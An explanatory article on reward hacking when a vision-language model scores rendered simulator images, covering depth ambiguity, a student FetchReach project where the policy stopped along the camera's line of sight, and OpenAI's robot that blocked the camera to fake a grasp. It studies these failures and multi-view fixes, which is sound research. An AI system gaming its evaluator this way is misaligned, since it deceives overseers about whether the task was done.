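# Reward hacking when a vision-language model scores rendered images, and how far several viewpoints prevent it

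## How does a picture become a reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a system, the *policy*, by trial and error. The policy chooses actions in an environment. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. A learning algorithm changes the policy to increase its total reward over an episode. The reward is the algorithm's only description of the task, so training favors whatever raises that total.

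The reward for some behaviours is easy to write. A programmer who wants a simulated robot to stand up can reward the height of its centre of mass. Kneeling and folding a cloth are harder. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL-VLM-F* that a formula for folding a cloth would have to track many points on the fabric, and that these points can change from one fold to the next. People can compare the robot's attempts instead, but each comparison carries little information, so training needs a great many.

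A vision-language model (VLM), a model trained on images and text together that can compare or discuss them, offers a way to avoid both problems. The simulator *renders* its current state by computing a picture of the scene from a chosen camera position. The VLM, acting as the *judge*, scores how well the picture matches a written instruction, and that score becomes the reward. Specifying a new behaviour then requires only one new sentence, with no hand-written formula or human labels.

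### Reward hacking and ordinary error

The judge's score stands in for what the designer wants, and the two can come apart. *Reward hacking* is gaining a high reward without doing the task that the designer meant the reward to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect under the stand-in, and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ the total under the reward the designer really has in mind. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

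$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

A step from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the measured reward but lowers the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic earns more reward than one that cleans the bedroom and kitchen, although the second robot did twice as much of what the owner wanted.

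This condition is very easy to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards fails to meet it only if one of the two is constant. A VLM's score is therefore almost always hackable, and the practical question is whether training reaches the bad policies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes counting optimisation of the stand-in as hacking when the true reward ends up below that of some ordinary base policy. In its traffic simulation, a reward for average speed led autonomous cars to block the motorway on-ramps, so motorway traffic ran freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward fell below what typical human driving achieves. Detecting such a case requires a *ground-truth measure* of success, which comes from the simulator's state or from people and does not depend on the judge.

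A judge can also make mistakes that don't lead to reward hacking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses such mistakes for language models in a simplified setting with one prompt and a finite set of answers. An erroneous score usually does little harm if it lies below the policy's average score at the start of training, or if it belongs to an answer that the policy almost never gives. An unfairly low score for a mediocre answer can even help, by keeping the policy from settling on that answer. The dangerous error is a high score for a bad result. A robot's episode is a longer decision problem than a single answer, so the theorems do not transfer directly, but I see no reason why the asymmetry between wrongly high and wrongly low scores should disappear.

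*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in three game-like environments, agents with VLM rewards often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring. When the two kinds of error were simulated separately, false positives (reward for a wrong trajectory) reduced performance more than false negatives. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents drifted towards the easiest actions that earned any similarity reward, such as moving in a particular direction. Scoring errors can lead to reward hacking in this way because a frozen VLM gives the same picture the same score every time. Its mistakes do not average out as random noise would, so a policy that finds one can return to it.

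### From simulator state to policy update

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the general scheme in one line:

$$R(s) = \text{VLM}(l, \psi(s), c).$$

Here $s$ is the simulator's state, $\psi(s)$ is the picture rendered from it, $l$ is the instruction, and $c$ is optional context, such as earlier dialogue with the judge.

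In the main experiments, the policy acts and the simulator computes where the robot's body ends up. The program stores this transition in a buffer without a reward. Once the buffer holds 3,200 transitions, the renderer draws the states and the judge scores the pictures as a batch. The program stores each transition again with its score, and soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control, uses the scored transitions to adjust the policy's weights. The cycle then repeats. One training run took 10 million steps in episodes of 100 steps, with rendering and scoring spread over four graphics cards, which partly explains why the time per query matters so much when choosing a judge.

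Information about the task can leak into training by other routes. In the standard version of CartPole, a toy problem in which a cart balances a pole, the episode ends when the pole falls. Any positive reward would teach the agent to balance, because longer episodes collect more reward. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore removed the early endings, so that the agent had to learn from the judge's scores.

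The policy and the judge can also receive different information. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the policy receives the simulator's state directly, while the reward comes from images. The policy therefore acts on exact positions that the judge can only infer from pixels.

### Judges that compare embeddings

The simplest judges never produce a word. CLIP, the most common of them, consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Training on captioned images pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. The *CLIP score* is the cosine of the angle between the two:

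$$R_{\text{CLIP}}(s) = \frac{\text{CLIP}_L(l) \cdot \text{CLIP}_I(\psi(s))}{\lVert \text{CLIP}_L(l) \rVert \, \lVert \text{CLIP}_I(\psi(s)) \rVert}$$

where $\text{CLIP}_L$ encodes the text and $\text{CLIP}_I$ the picture. The score is cheap, since the program computes the text embedding once and reuses it for the whole run.

Much of an image embedding has nothing to do with the task: the colour of the floor, say, or the style of the graphics. Rocamonde and colleagues tried to remove some of this with a second, neutral description of the scene. For the instruction "a humanoid robot kneeling" the baseline text is "a humanoid robot". Let $\mathbf{g}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ be the embeddings of the goal text, the baseline text and the picture, each scaled to length one, and let $L$ be the line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$. The goal-baseline reward is

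$$R_{\text{CLIP-Reg}}(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \alpha\,\text{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g} \right\rVert^2.$$

The term $\text{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s}$ is the point on the line nearest to the picture's embedding. The weight $\alpha$ sets how far the formula moves the embedding towards that point before measuring the distance to the goal. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula gives the plain CLIP score. At $\alpha = 1$ only the position along the line counts, so the score ignores everything that does not separate "kneeling robot" from "robot". The weight is adjustable because the line may miss something relevant. On the kneeling task, the correction brought the scores closer to human labels, mostly for the smaller CLIP models. On the three humanoid tasks that had failed without it, the correction did not help, and larger values of $\alpha$ made the behaviour worse.

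In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind instead compared the picture with both the instruction and a set of other possible goals. They converted the similarities into a probability for each goal, then gave a reward of 1 if the probability of the instructed goal passed a threshold and 0 otherwise. Their agents learned to find and lift objects in a simulated house and to open apps on an emulated phone. The model's reward differed systematically from the ground truth, but the two rose together, and the team saw no reward hacking within its training budget. This result is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about longer training.

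Cosine similarity has known weaknesses as a measure of success. Huang and colleagues showed that it can stay high when a trajectory completes only half of a two-part instruction or does the parts in the wrong order. *Preference VLM* (2025) plots the CLIP score as an expert performs a manipulation task and finds that the score follows the expert's progress only loosely.

### A humanoid trained from single sentences

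An experiment by Rocamonde and colleagues made the approach widely known. Others had already used CLIP for rewards, but earlier success with written instructions in robot manipulation had depended on fine-tuning the model on a purpose-built dataset. Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP without fine-tuning. They took a standard simulated humanoid, wrote one sentence for each of eight postures, and kept the first wording they tried.

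| Task | What the rater required | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | both knees on the floor, in balance | 100% |
| Lotus position | seated, knees on the floor and outwards, feet inwards | 100% |
| Standing up | upright without falling | 100% |
| Arms raised | standing with both arms up | 100% |
| Doing the splits | side splits with legs stretched on the floor | 100% |
| Hands on hips | both hands at the base of the hips, not on the chest | 64% |
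| Arms crossed | arms really crossed, not just hands touching | 0% |
| Standing on one leg | one foot on the floor, in balance | 0% |

The simulator has no built-in measure of most of these postures, so one author watched 100 episodes per task and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the posture for at least half of it. The team calls this protocol very basic and possibly biased, and published videos so that others could check. Because the rater worked from videos, the success rates, like the reward, depend on what a camera showed.

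The paper offers two conjectures about why these tasks failed. The humanoid has round feet, which may make standing on one leg impossible in that simulator. Standing with crossed arms or hands on hips looks much like plain standing, and CLIP may be unable to detect such small differences.

The size of the judge made a drastic difference. On the kneeling task, policies trained with three smaller CLIP models succeeded in 0% of episodes, while policies trained with the largest public one succeeded in 100%, over two training runs each. However, the distance between the judge's scores and human labels of the same pictures shrank steadily with model size and did not predict this jump. For a task with clear goal states, that distance equals $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores and the labels. Agreement with people on a fixed set of pictures is thus a poor guide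 to whether a policy can learn from the judge.

### Judges that answer questions

Wang and colleagues ran the CLIP score on seven tasks and found that it solved only the easiest, CartPole. Much of the work since 2023 has shifted to generative VLMs, which can take several pictures and reply in text. Researchers can get a number from these models in several ways.

The obvious method is to request an *absolute score*. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reproduces a prompt that requests a completion percentage, from 0 for the initial state to 100 for the finished task. The prompt includes a warning that the frames may be in random order, so that the model cannot simply give later frames higher marks. However, raw scores can be uninformative. When Wang and colleagues asked for a number between 0 and 1 on a drawer-opening task, the learned reward stayed at zero throughout, probably because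 most of the answers were 0.

Their own method asks for *better-or-worse comparisons*. The VLM receives two pictures from the policy's recent attempts, first describes how well each meets the goal, and then names the better one or declares no difference. A small network $r$ learns to assign each picture a value that agrees with these verdicts, under the assumption that

$$P(\text{picture 1 beats picture 0}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_0} + e^{r_1}}.$$

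This is the Bradley–Terry model, long used to rank players from game results. The values of $r$ serve as the reward, and the program recomputes all stored rewards whenever the network changes. The method beat raw scores and CLIP scores on all seven tasks, and on six it matched or surpassed training on comparisons from the simulator's own reward. The VLM's judgments were least reliable when the two pictures showed similar progress, as they do late in training, when a policy is nearly right. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines both ideas. It learns two models from the same kind of judgments, one that assigns a value to single states and one that compares consecutive pictures for progress or regression.

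A *rubric score* replaces the open scale with a few fixed grades, such as the grades from 1 to 5 that *RoboReward* (2026) uses for a whole episode. A *success probability* is taken from the probabilities that a VLM assigns to each possible next word before it prints an answer. *TOPReward* (2026) uses the probability of an answer that affirms completion instead of a percentage written out as text. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a plain yes-or-no question produced too many false positives, so it counts an episode as successful only when the probability of "yes" exceeds 0.8. This stricter standard substantially reduced false positives on 40 episodes that the team labelled by hand.

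*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 114 methods and sorts them by what their output means: whether the task is done, how far along it is, which of two executions is better, how much time or return remains, or some mixture of these. Many newer judges are trained on large collections of robot recordings, including failures, while others still use general models without further training. *D&A* (2026) uses one VLM call to describe the video and a separate call, with no shared context, to assess the description against the instruction. *MARVL* (2026) gives the VLM a smaller role, adding its weighted reward to the simulator's own success signal.

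### What the renderer contributes

Someone has to decide what image each of these judges receives, and that choice can have a large effect. In MountainCar, a toy problem in which a car must climb a hill, Rocamonde and colleagues could not train a successful policy with the standard line-drawing graphics. When they added realistic textures to the car and the mountain but kept the same physics, judge and sentence, they got 100% success for most values of $\alpha$. They suspect that CLIP scores realistic pictures better because such pictures resemble its training data.

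Rocamonde and colleagues repeated the test on the kneeling humanoid. Success was 36% with the original graphics and camera, 91% with more realistic textures, and 100% with both the new textures and a new camera position. The original camera followed the robot, which could make some postures impossible to judge, and they replaced it with a fixed camera angled slightly downwards. They did not try the new camera with the old textures, so the nine-point gain from changing the camera was shown only for a model that could already interpret the images fairly well.

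Other choices about what the VLM sees are easier to overlook. On three manipulation tasks, Wang and colleagues made the robot transparent so that the VLM would focus on the object. That probably helps when success depends on where a ball ends up, but it also removes any evidence of how the ball got there. Scoring a video also requires choosing frames. *VLAW* reduces each episode to 16, so the VLM gets no images of what happens between them.

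The basic difficulty with the reward $R(s) = \text{VLM}(l, \psi(s), c)$ is that it depends on the state $s$ only through the picture $\psi(s)$. Two states that produce the same picture receive the same reward, however different they are in the simulator.

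## What does a single picture leave undecided?

How often two different states produce the same picture depends on how a camera turns three dimensions into two. Renderers usually imitate the simplest camera there is, a dark box with a pinhole in one wall. Exactly one ray from each visible point in the scene passes through the hole, and it lands at one place on the image. Put the hole at the origin. Let $Z$ be a point's distance in front of the camera (its *depth*), $X$ its distance to the side and $Y$ its distance up or down. If $f$ is the distance from the hole to the image (the *focal length*), similar triangles give the point's position in the picture:

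$$x' = f\,\frac{X}{Z}, \qquad y' = f\,\frac{Y}{Z}.$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes distant things look small, but it also throws the depth away. Multiply $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ by the same positive number $k$, and $k$ cancels:

$$f\,\frac{kX}{kZ} = f\,\frac{X}{Z}.$$

The points $(kX, kY, kZ)$ form a straight line from the camera, called the *line of sight*, and they all land on the same pixel. One picture therefore fixes a point's direction but not its distance, a problem called *depth ambiguity*. The robotics text *Stereo Vision and Structure From Motion* notes that even if we know the camera perfectly, we cannot reconstruct a point's depth from one image without additional information.

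### Equal pictures get equal rewards

A larger or better-trained judge cannot resolve this ambiguity, because the reward depends on the state only through the picture. For the same instruction, any judge must give states that look identical the same score, or the same distribution of scores if it samples its answers at random. At best, it can estimate from its training data how likely the picture is to show a real grasp. If 90% of the states behind a certain picture in that data were real grasps, a score of 0.9 would be sensible. But a policy in training does not draw its states from that data. It may reach only the failures, and each of them would still receive 0.9.

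Projection also biases errors toward false positives. The textbook chapter *Pinhole Image Formation and linear perspective* says that projection keeps straight lines straight and keeps a point on a line on that line in the picture. Projection does not preserve lengths or angles. If a gripper touches a ball in full view, the two therefore meet in the picture, but they can also meet in the picture without touching. A judge that relies on contact in the picture will rarely miss a visible grasp but can easily accept a false one, which is the more dangerous mistake in a reward.

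### A gripper 0.4 m short of its target

Suppose a camera is 2 m from a target and a robot's gripper has stopped directly between them, 0.4 m from the target. The centres of the gripper and the target fall on the same pixel, so the sideways offset in the picture is zero, as it would be after a perfect reach.

Now swing the camera around the target by an angle $\theta$, keeping it 2 m away and pointed at the target. The gap ran straight along the old line of sight, but part of it now runs across the new one:

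$$\text{sideways offset} = 0.4 \sin\theta \ \text{metres}.$$

The last column below gives this in pixels for a picture 448 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, using the gripper's new depth, $2 - 0.4\cos\theta$.

| Camera angle | Sideways offset | Offset in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (front) | 0 m | 0 pixels |
| 10° | 0.07 m | about 17 pixels |
| 30° | 0.20 m | about 47 pixels |
| 90° (side) | 0.40 m | about 78 pixels |
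| 180° (opposite) | 0 m | 0 pixels |

The side camera shows the whole gap, but the camera at 10 degrees shows only 7 cm of it, which a judge could easily mistake for a slight misalignment.

Two pictures together can fix a depth by *triangulation*. Each picture places the point somewhere on a line of sight, and the point must lie where the two lines cross. For two parallel cameras a distance $T$ apart, the textbook chapter *Stereo Vision* derives

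$$Z = \frac{fT}{x_L - x_R},$$

where $x_L$ and $x_R$ are the point's horizontal positions in the left and right pictures. When the cameras are close together this difference is small, so an error of one pixel changes the answer a great deal. In the gripper example, one pixel stands for about 2.4 cm of the gap at 10 degrees and about 0.5 cm at 90 degrees.

The camera at 180 degrees views the gripper along the same line as the front camera, but from the opposite side, so the two lines of sight don't cross at a single point. The gripper could slide anywhere along that line between the cameras without moving sideways in either picture. For a point slightly off the line, the pair gives some depth information, but less the closer the point is to the line.

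An opposite camera can still help because it shows the back of objects. If the gripper covers the target in the front picture, the opposite picture shows the target's far side and whether any finger has closed around it.

### Depth cues within one picture

The argument so far has treated the gripper and the target as points, but a picture of solid objects also shows their apparent size. At 1.6 m from the front camera, the gripper looks $2/1.6 = 1.25$ times as large as it would at the target, 2 m away. A judge with an accurate estimate of the gripper's expected size could detect the gap from that camera alone. Exactly identical pictures are therefore less common than the point argument suggests, and whether the judge detects the gap depends largely on whether it uses the available cues.

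Each depth cue in a single picture has limits. Apparent size reveals an object's depth only if its real size is known. Otherwise a small object nearby looks like a large one far away, an ambiguity that the *Perception Lecture Notes* from New York University describe for human vision with one eye. Forced perspective in films relies on this ambiguity. The *Lord of the Rings* films put hobbits and a wizard at different distances from the camera so that they seemed to stand together at different sizes. Shadows can show where a floating ball is, as *Other monocular cues* illustrates, but only if the renderer draws them and they fall inside the frame. Overlap shows which of two objects is nearer but not by how much, since a gripper covers a target whether it is 1 cm or 40 cm in front of it.

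Height in the frame also indicates distance for objects that stand on a common surface. If an observer at height $h$ above the sea measures the angle $\alpha$ from the horizon down to a boat, the boat's distance is $h/\tan\alpha$. This works because the boat floats on the same surface that stretches to the horizon, so it doesn't work for a gripper in mid-air.

Neural networks can learn to combine such cues to estimate the depth of every pixel. According to *Learning to Estimate Depth from a Single Image*, these estimates generally have an arbitrary overall scale until someone supplies one real distance.

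Some depth cues are far more common in photographs than others. *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026) examined an earlier benchmark made mostly of real images and found that 60–80% of its images contained overlap, height in the frame, relative size and converging lines. Five other cues appeared in fewer than 10%. Relying on the common cues is statistically reasonable for a model trained on photographs, but it can cause errors when a rendered scene breaks the usual pattern.

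In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) asked eleven VLMs which of two objects was closer, and built rendered scenes in which size or height in the frame suggested the wrong answer. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, was right 94.4% of the time when both cues agreed with the true depth. Its accuracy fell to 50.2%, no better than guessing, when the farther object looked larger, and to 42.8% when height was misleading. The drop was smaller on real photographs, where accuracy fell from 89.2% to between 75% and 78%.

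The model had registered the depth. On the scenes with misleading height, a linear classifier that read the model's internal representations of the two objects recovered their true order 99.0% of the time. When Zou and Marttinen strengthened that signal, correct answers rose from 42.8% to 71.4%. The same intervention barely helped some other models, so strengthening a readable signal does not always correct the answer. For rewards, the results on rendered scenes probably matter more than those on photographs, since training can push a policy towards odd arrangements however rare they are in ordinary pictures. The next section gives measurements of such depth errors in a VLM that was supplying the reward.

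### Occlusion, cropping and time

Depth cues can't reveal a surface hidden behind an opaque object. This *occlusion* also limits triangulation, which needs the same point to be visible in two pictures.

An extra camera view can help robot policies that act on images. *UniviewVLA* (2026) reports that, on six tasks with blocked views, a policy with two cameras succeeded 40.0% of the time and one with three cameras 66.3%. In the hardest task, where other objects largely hid a switch, the third camera raised success only from 4% to 16%. These cameras guided a policy rather than a judge, but a judge with the same two pictures would lack the same information.

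An apparent counterexample in the same experiment is a version with no third camera, which reached 67.0% by generating the missing view with a learned model. Such a model fills in what similar scenes usually contain, which is often enough for choosing an action. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026), a study of robot policies with obstructed views, cautions that an imagined view may be wrong when the real one holds very little evidence. If the imagined view depends only on the original picture, it also cannot help a reward distinguish two states that share that picture, because both get the same imagined view and so the same score.

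Cropping discards everything outside the frame and has the same geometric effect as a longer focal length. A wider view brings back the missing parts but shows everything in less detail. Halving the focal length $f$ halves every offset in the picture, so the 17-pixel offset at 10 degrees would shrink to about 8.

A still image also omits motion. A simulator's state includes both positions and velocities, but a single frame shows only the positions. A humanoid standing still and one falling through the upright position can look identical from every camera at that instant. Distinguishing them requires more frames, so still images are a poor basis for rewarding repeated movements such as walking.

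### Three sources of error

A judge can give a bad result a high score because the picture lacks the necessary information, because the judge misreads what the picture shows, or because the judge matches the instruction to the wrong thing. All three appear in *CueClash* (Dan, 2026), a benchmark of true-or-false statements about rendered cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones. For half of the statements, a simple reading of the flat picture gives the wrong answer. At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were 18 to 37 percentage points less accurate on that half.

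*Missing information* affects statements about touching, because in some scenes a third object hides the point of contact. Claude Opus 5.5 got only 10% of the statements about these hidden contacts right from the picture. All three models answered 99 to 100% of the benchmark's statements correctly, including those about hidden contacts, once they received the objects' coordinates and a numerical definition of each relation.

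*Misreading* is clearest in questions about whether an object would fit through a gap. In one scene, a cube covers 132 pixels and the gap only 60, because the cube is nearer the camera. The gap actually measures 1.85 units and the cube 1.12. All three models answered that the cube would not fit when given the picture, but that it would when given a map drawn to scale. On the fit questions with a misleading picture, GPT-5.5 was right 33% of the time, or 57% with high reasoning effort. Supplying pixel measurements and depths as text alongside the picture removed most of its bias towards judging by apparent size. Its difficulty was therefore mainly in getting those quantities from the picture.

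*Matching the instruction to the wrong thing* can happen without a picture. Given only exact coordinates, the models still showed a gap of 10 to 28 points on statements about one object being "between" two others. The gap vanished when Dan added a numerical definition, because the models had been using a looser meaning of the word than the benchmark's. The comparable mistake in robotics is the *wrong-object failure*, in which the robot performs the instructed action on an object the instruction did not name. A judge that accepts a blue cup in place of a red one may do so from any angle.

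Adding viewpoints can in principle remove only the errors caused by missing information, and only if one of the new images shows what was missing. A new viewpoint may avoid a misreading by showing a gap in depth as a sideways gap, but the model can misread the new image too.

The judge must also combine the views. *Isolating Perception for Multi-View Planning under Occlusion-Induced Partial Observability* (Nguyen, Kayan and colleagues, 2026) separated perception from combining and planning in a block-stacking benchmark where blocks hide one another. The VLM reported only what each view showed, and conventional solvers did the rest. On problems chosen for being hard for each model, the share of successful plans rose from 1% to 97% for Gemma-4-31B and from 3% to 84% for Gemini-3.1-Pro, so the pictures already contained much of the information the models needed.

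### The gripper that only seemed to grasp

The best-known case of a policy exploiting a camera's position predates VLM judges. OpenAI reported it in *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about joint work with DeepMind that *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes in full. People compared pairs of short clips, and a program turned their choices into a reward, much as Wang and colleagues later did with a VLM's comparisons.

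A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned instead to put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The human evaluators rewarded what looked right from the camera's position. People judge depth very well in daily life, so the case suggests that a more capable judge would not by itself have prevented this.

OpenAI drew thick white lines into the scene to help the evaluators estimate depth, rather than adding a second camera. It reports that this dealt with the problem but gives no success rates. The lines visibly distinguished states that had looked much alike, so a renderer can add information without moving the camera. It is less certain that a VLM would use such help. When Zou and Marttinen gave Qwen3-VL-8B an estimated depth map along with each rendered picture, its accuracy rose from 42.8% to 51.8% where height was misleading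 but fell from 50.2% to 48.6% where size was misleading.

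## Does training find the blind spot, and does a second camera close it?

Geometrically, a policy *could* earn a high reward by stopping anywhere on the camera's line of sight, but training might not lead it there. The most direct test with a VLM as judge is a 2025 course project by three Stanford students, who used Gemma-3 27B, an open model from Google, to reward a simulated robot arm for reaching a red target. The project is small and was not peer reviewed, but the students recorded the gripper's final position in three dimensions, so they could see in which direction it missed.

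### The reaching task and its prompt

The students used FetchReach, a standard robotics exercise. According to its documentation, Farama Foundation's *Reach*, the gripper starts at a fixed position and has 50 time steps to reach a target. The simulator places the target at random, up to 0.15 m away along each of three axes, and a reach succeeds if the gripper is less than 0.05 m from it. As a baseline, these figures imply that a gripper that never moved would be within 0.05 m of about 2% of the targets and within 0.12 m of about 27%.

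In the standard exercise, the policy receives the positions of the gripper and the target as numbers and gets no images. The students replaced the simulator's reward with Gemma's score of a rendered image.

The prompt defined the score as the negative of the distance *in pixels* between the gripper and the target, so a gap of 10 pixels should score −10. It also told Gemma that if the red sphere was not visible, the gripper must be covering it and so was probably close.

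Both instructions encourage the exploit. Pixel distance ignores depth, so even a judge that measured it perfectly would give the top score to a gripper anywhere on the camera's line of sight through the target. The rule about hidden targets rewards the trick that OpenAI's robot found in 2017, when it put its manipulator between the camera and the object. The project therefore shows what a policy does with a reward that ignores depth. Since the prompt is part of the reason the reward ignores depth, the project is not a clean test of whether Gemma can perceive it.

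### Scores before training

Before training, the students compared Gemma's rewards with the negative of the true distance at different gripper positions. A correlation of 1 would mean the reward rose in step with closeness.

| Position of the gripper relative to the target | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Offset parallel to the image | 0.6 |
| Random offset | 0.1 |
| Offset along the camera's axis | −0.2 |

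Along the camera's axis, the reward gave no useful guidance and, if anything, tended to be slightly higher farther from the target. Even sideways, the correlation was a modest 0.6, which means the scores account for only about 36% of the variation in distance.

The low correlation for random positions is harder to explain by depth alone. If the true offsets followed a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, a judge that measured the offset in the picture perfectly would still give scores that correlate with the true distance at about 0.8, because a gripper far from the target in space is usually far from it in the picture too. Adding enough noise to bring the sideways correlation down to 0.6 would lower this to roughly 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.5, but the students found 0.1. The hidden-target rule and the gripper's changing apparent size may have contributed. The sample may also have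 been small; the write-up does not give the number of test pictures.

### Where the gripper stopped

The students then trained a policy on Gemma's rewards and tested it on 100 random targets. More than 80% of the gripper's final positions lay in a narrow corridor running from the camera through the target, because the policy had learned to line the gripper up with the target in the picture. Only 7% of the attempts succeeded, not much better than the 2% expected from a gripper that never moved.

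The gripper's coordinates show the same pattern. The camera looked diagonally across the workspace, at 45 degrees, so a move along its line of sight changed the horizontal coordinates $x$ and $y$ together. The gripper's final $x$ and $y$ offsets from the target had a correlation of 0.90.

The write-up also gives correlations of 0.39 between $x$ and the height $z$ and −0.49 between $y$ and $z$, which cannot both be right. If $x$ and $y$ correlate at 0.90 and $x$ and $z$ at 0.39, the correlation between $y$ and $z$ must lie between about −0.05 and 0.75. A wrong sign would explain the conflict. The main finding does not depend on these two numbers, because the plotted positions also show the corridor, but the error is a reason to treat the project's other figures with some caution.

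Depth errors may not account for every failure. The write-up gives the corridor a standard deviation of 0.08. If that figure is the corridor's width in metres, sideways error would have put many attempts outside the 0.05 m threshold even at the correct depth.

### Adding a side view

The students ran 128 copies of the environment in parallel to collect data faster. To fix the blind spot, they rendered half of the copies from the front and half from the side, and trained one policy on all of them. The success rate rose from 7% to 41%, and 95% of the attempts ended within 0.12 m of the target. The obvious bias along the camera's axis disappeared.

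A simplified calculation shows why. Let $d$ be the gripper's error along the front camera's line of sight, $s$ its sideways error and $h$ its error in height. Ignore perspective, and assume that the judge measures offsets in the picture exactly. The two cameras then give these rewards:

$$R_{\text{front}} = -\sqrt{s^2 + h^2}, \qquad R_{\text{side}} = -\sqrt{d^2 + h^2}.$$

The front camera's reward does not contain $d$, so with that camera alone the policy loses nothing by stopping short of the target. When each camera scores half of the episodes, the policy's average reward is

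$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{s^2 + h^2} + \sqrt{d^2 + h^2}\right).$$

This reaches its maximum of zero only when all three errors are zero. A gripper 0.4 m short of the target along the front camera's axis scores 0 from the front but −0.4 from the side, for an average of −0.2. Alternating the cameras in effect averages their scores without extra queries, since each state still needs only one picture.

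The argument depends on the policy having no information about which camera is scoring it. That should hold here, because the observations the Farama Foundation lists contain positions and velocities but nothing about the camera. A policy that received the judge's image as input could learn to line up with the front camera in some episodes and the side camera in others.

### Why most attempts still failed

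With the fix, 41 of every 100 attempts succeeded, and 54 of the 59 failures were near misses, ending between 0.05 and 0.12 m from the target.

The side camera turns a depth error into a sideways error, but Gemma's sideways scores were noisy too. The calculation above assumed exact measurements, while the students' own test gave a correlation of only 0.6. The scores are probably least informative near the target, where a few centimetres cover only a few pixels. The gripper may also start to hide the sphere there, and Gemma's instructions are to assume that a hidden sphere is close. The reward could therefore stop improving before the gripper comes within 0.05 m of the target. The students did not test this explanation.

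In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), the reward model RoboReward scored a physical robot arm from a single camera on tasks such as stacking a cube. Like Wang and colleagues' judge, it had trouble distinguishing near-successes from real ones, and the policy's success rate did not improve reliably. More cameras may help if they make the last few centimetres easier to see, but they do not by themselves make the judge more precise.

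### Weighing the result

The improvement from 7% to 41% is too large to attribute to a lucky choice of test targets. If both figures come from 100 attempts, their 95% confidence intervals are roughly 3–14% and 32–51%. These intervals don't account for variation between training runs, which can be large in reinforcement learning. The students acknowledge that long training times limited their number of runs, and they report no spread across runs, so the comparison may be between only two trained policies.

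It also lacks an important control, a policy trained with the side camera alone. If that policy had lined up with the side camera's axis, it would have shown that training on any single view leads to the exploit. If it had succeeded 41% of the time, the original camera may just have been badly placed. It is unclear from the write-up whether the "front" camera in the fix is the original diagonal one, so part of the gain could come from replacing a poor view.

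The project's abstract describes the fix as randomised camera angles, but the project used two fixed cameras. The difference probably matters little for a single visible target, since two perpendicular views are enough to locate a point. It could matter more in a cluttered scene, where a policy might find an incorrect position that looks right from both cameras. Random camera angles would make such a position harder to find.

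The write-up also gives inconsistent success rates for the policy trained with one camera, 7% in the results section and 0% in the discussion. Both are far below 41%, so the direction of the effect does not change. The students say that the fix is specific to this environment and that it would be easy to construct others where reward hacking remains possible.

In FAR AI's post *VLM-RM Specifying Rewards with Natural Language*, Rocamonde and colleagues report that they were surprised to find little evidence of reward hacking in their humanoid experiments. Smaller CLIP models had produced some behaviour that looked like it, but this disappeared with larger ones. Their tasks were very different, which may explain the apparent conflict with the result above. Kneeling does not require the robot to reach a particular depth, so a policy gains little from hiding a depth error, and a rater watching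 videos might miss one anyway.

### Other judges and the cost of asking them

The students also compared judges on three simpler exercises, none of which depends on depth in the way that reaching does.

| Exercise | CLIP | Generative VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Solved, with about three times the training steps | Qwen2.5-VL 32B solved it faster than the standard reward did |
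| Walking to a green square in a small grid | 0% | Gemma-3 27B reached 100% |
| Driving a taxi in a grid | 0% | Gemma-3 27B reached 93%, against 100% with the standard reward |

CLIP gave the goal in the green-square task the highest score, but its scores for the other squares ranged only from about 0.53 to 0.58. A step in the right direction therefore changed the reward very little, and the agent behaved almost at random. *MARVL* describes the same insensitivity to gradual progress in robot manipulation.

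The nearly flat scores may not fully explain the failure. In the standard version of this grid exercise, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal. If the students kept that rule, an agent earning about 0.55 per step could collect more reward by wandering than by finishing. Rocamonde and colleagues removed the early ending for CartPole, but the students do not mention doing so here. The students could also show the generative models 10 to 16 example pictures with suitable scores, an advantage that CLIP lacked.

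However, training with rewards from a generative VLM judge took 20 to 50 times longer than training with ordinary rewards. The reaching task took about 35 hours on a machine with four graphics cards, even with the parallel environments. At that ratio, training with an ordinary reward would take between about 40 minutes and two hours. The slow training also weakens the evidence, because each repeat run or missing control would take another day and a half.

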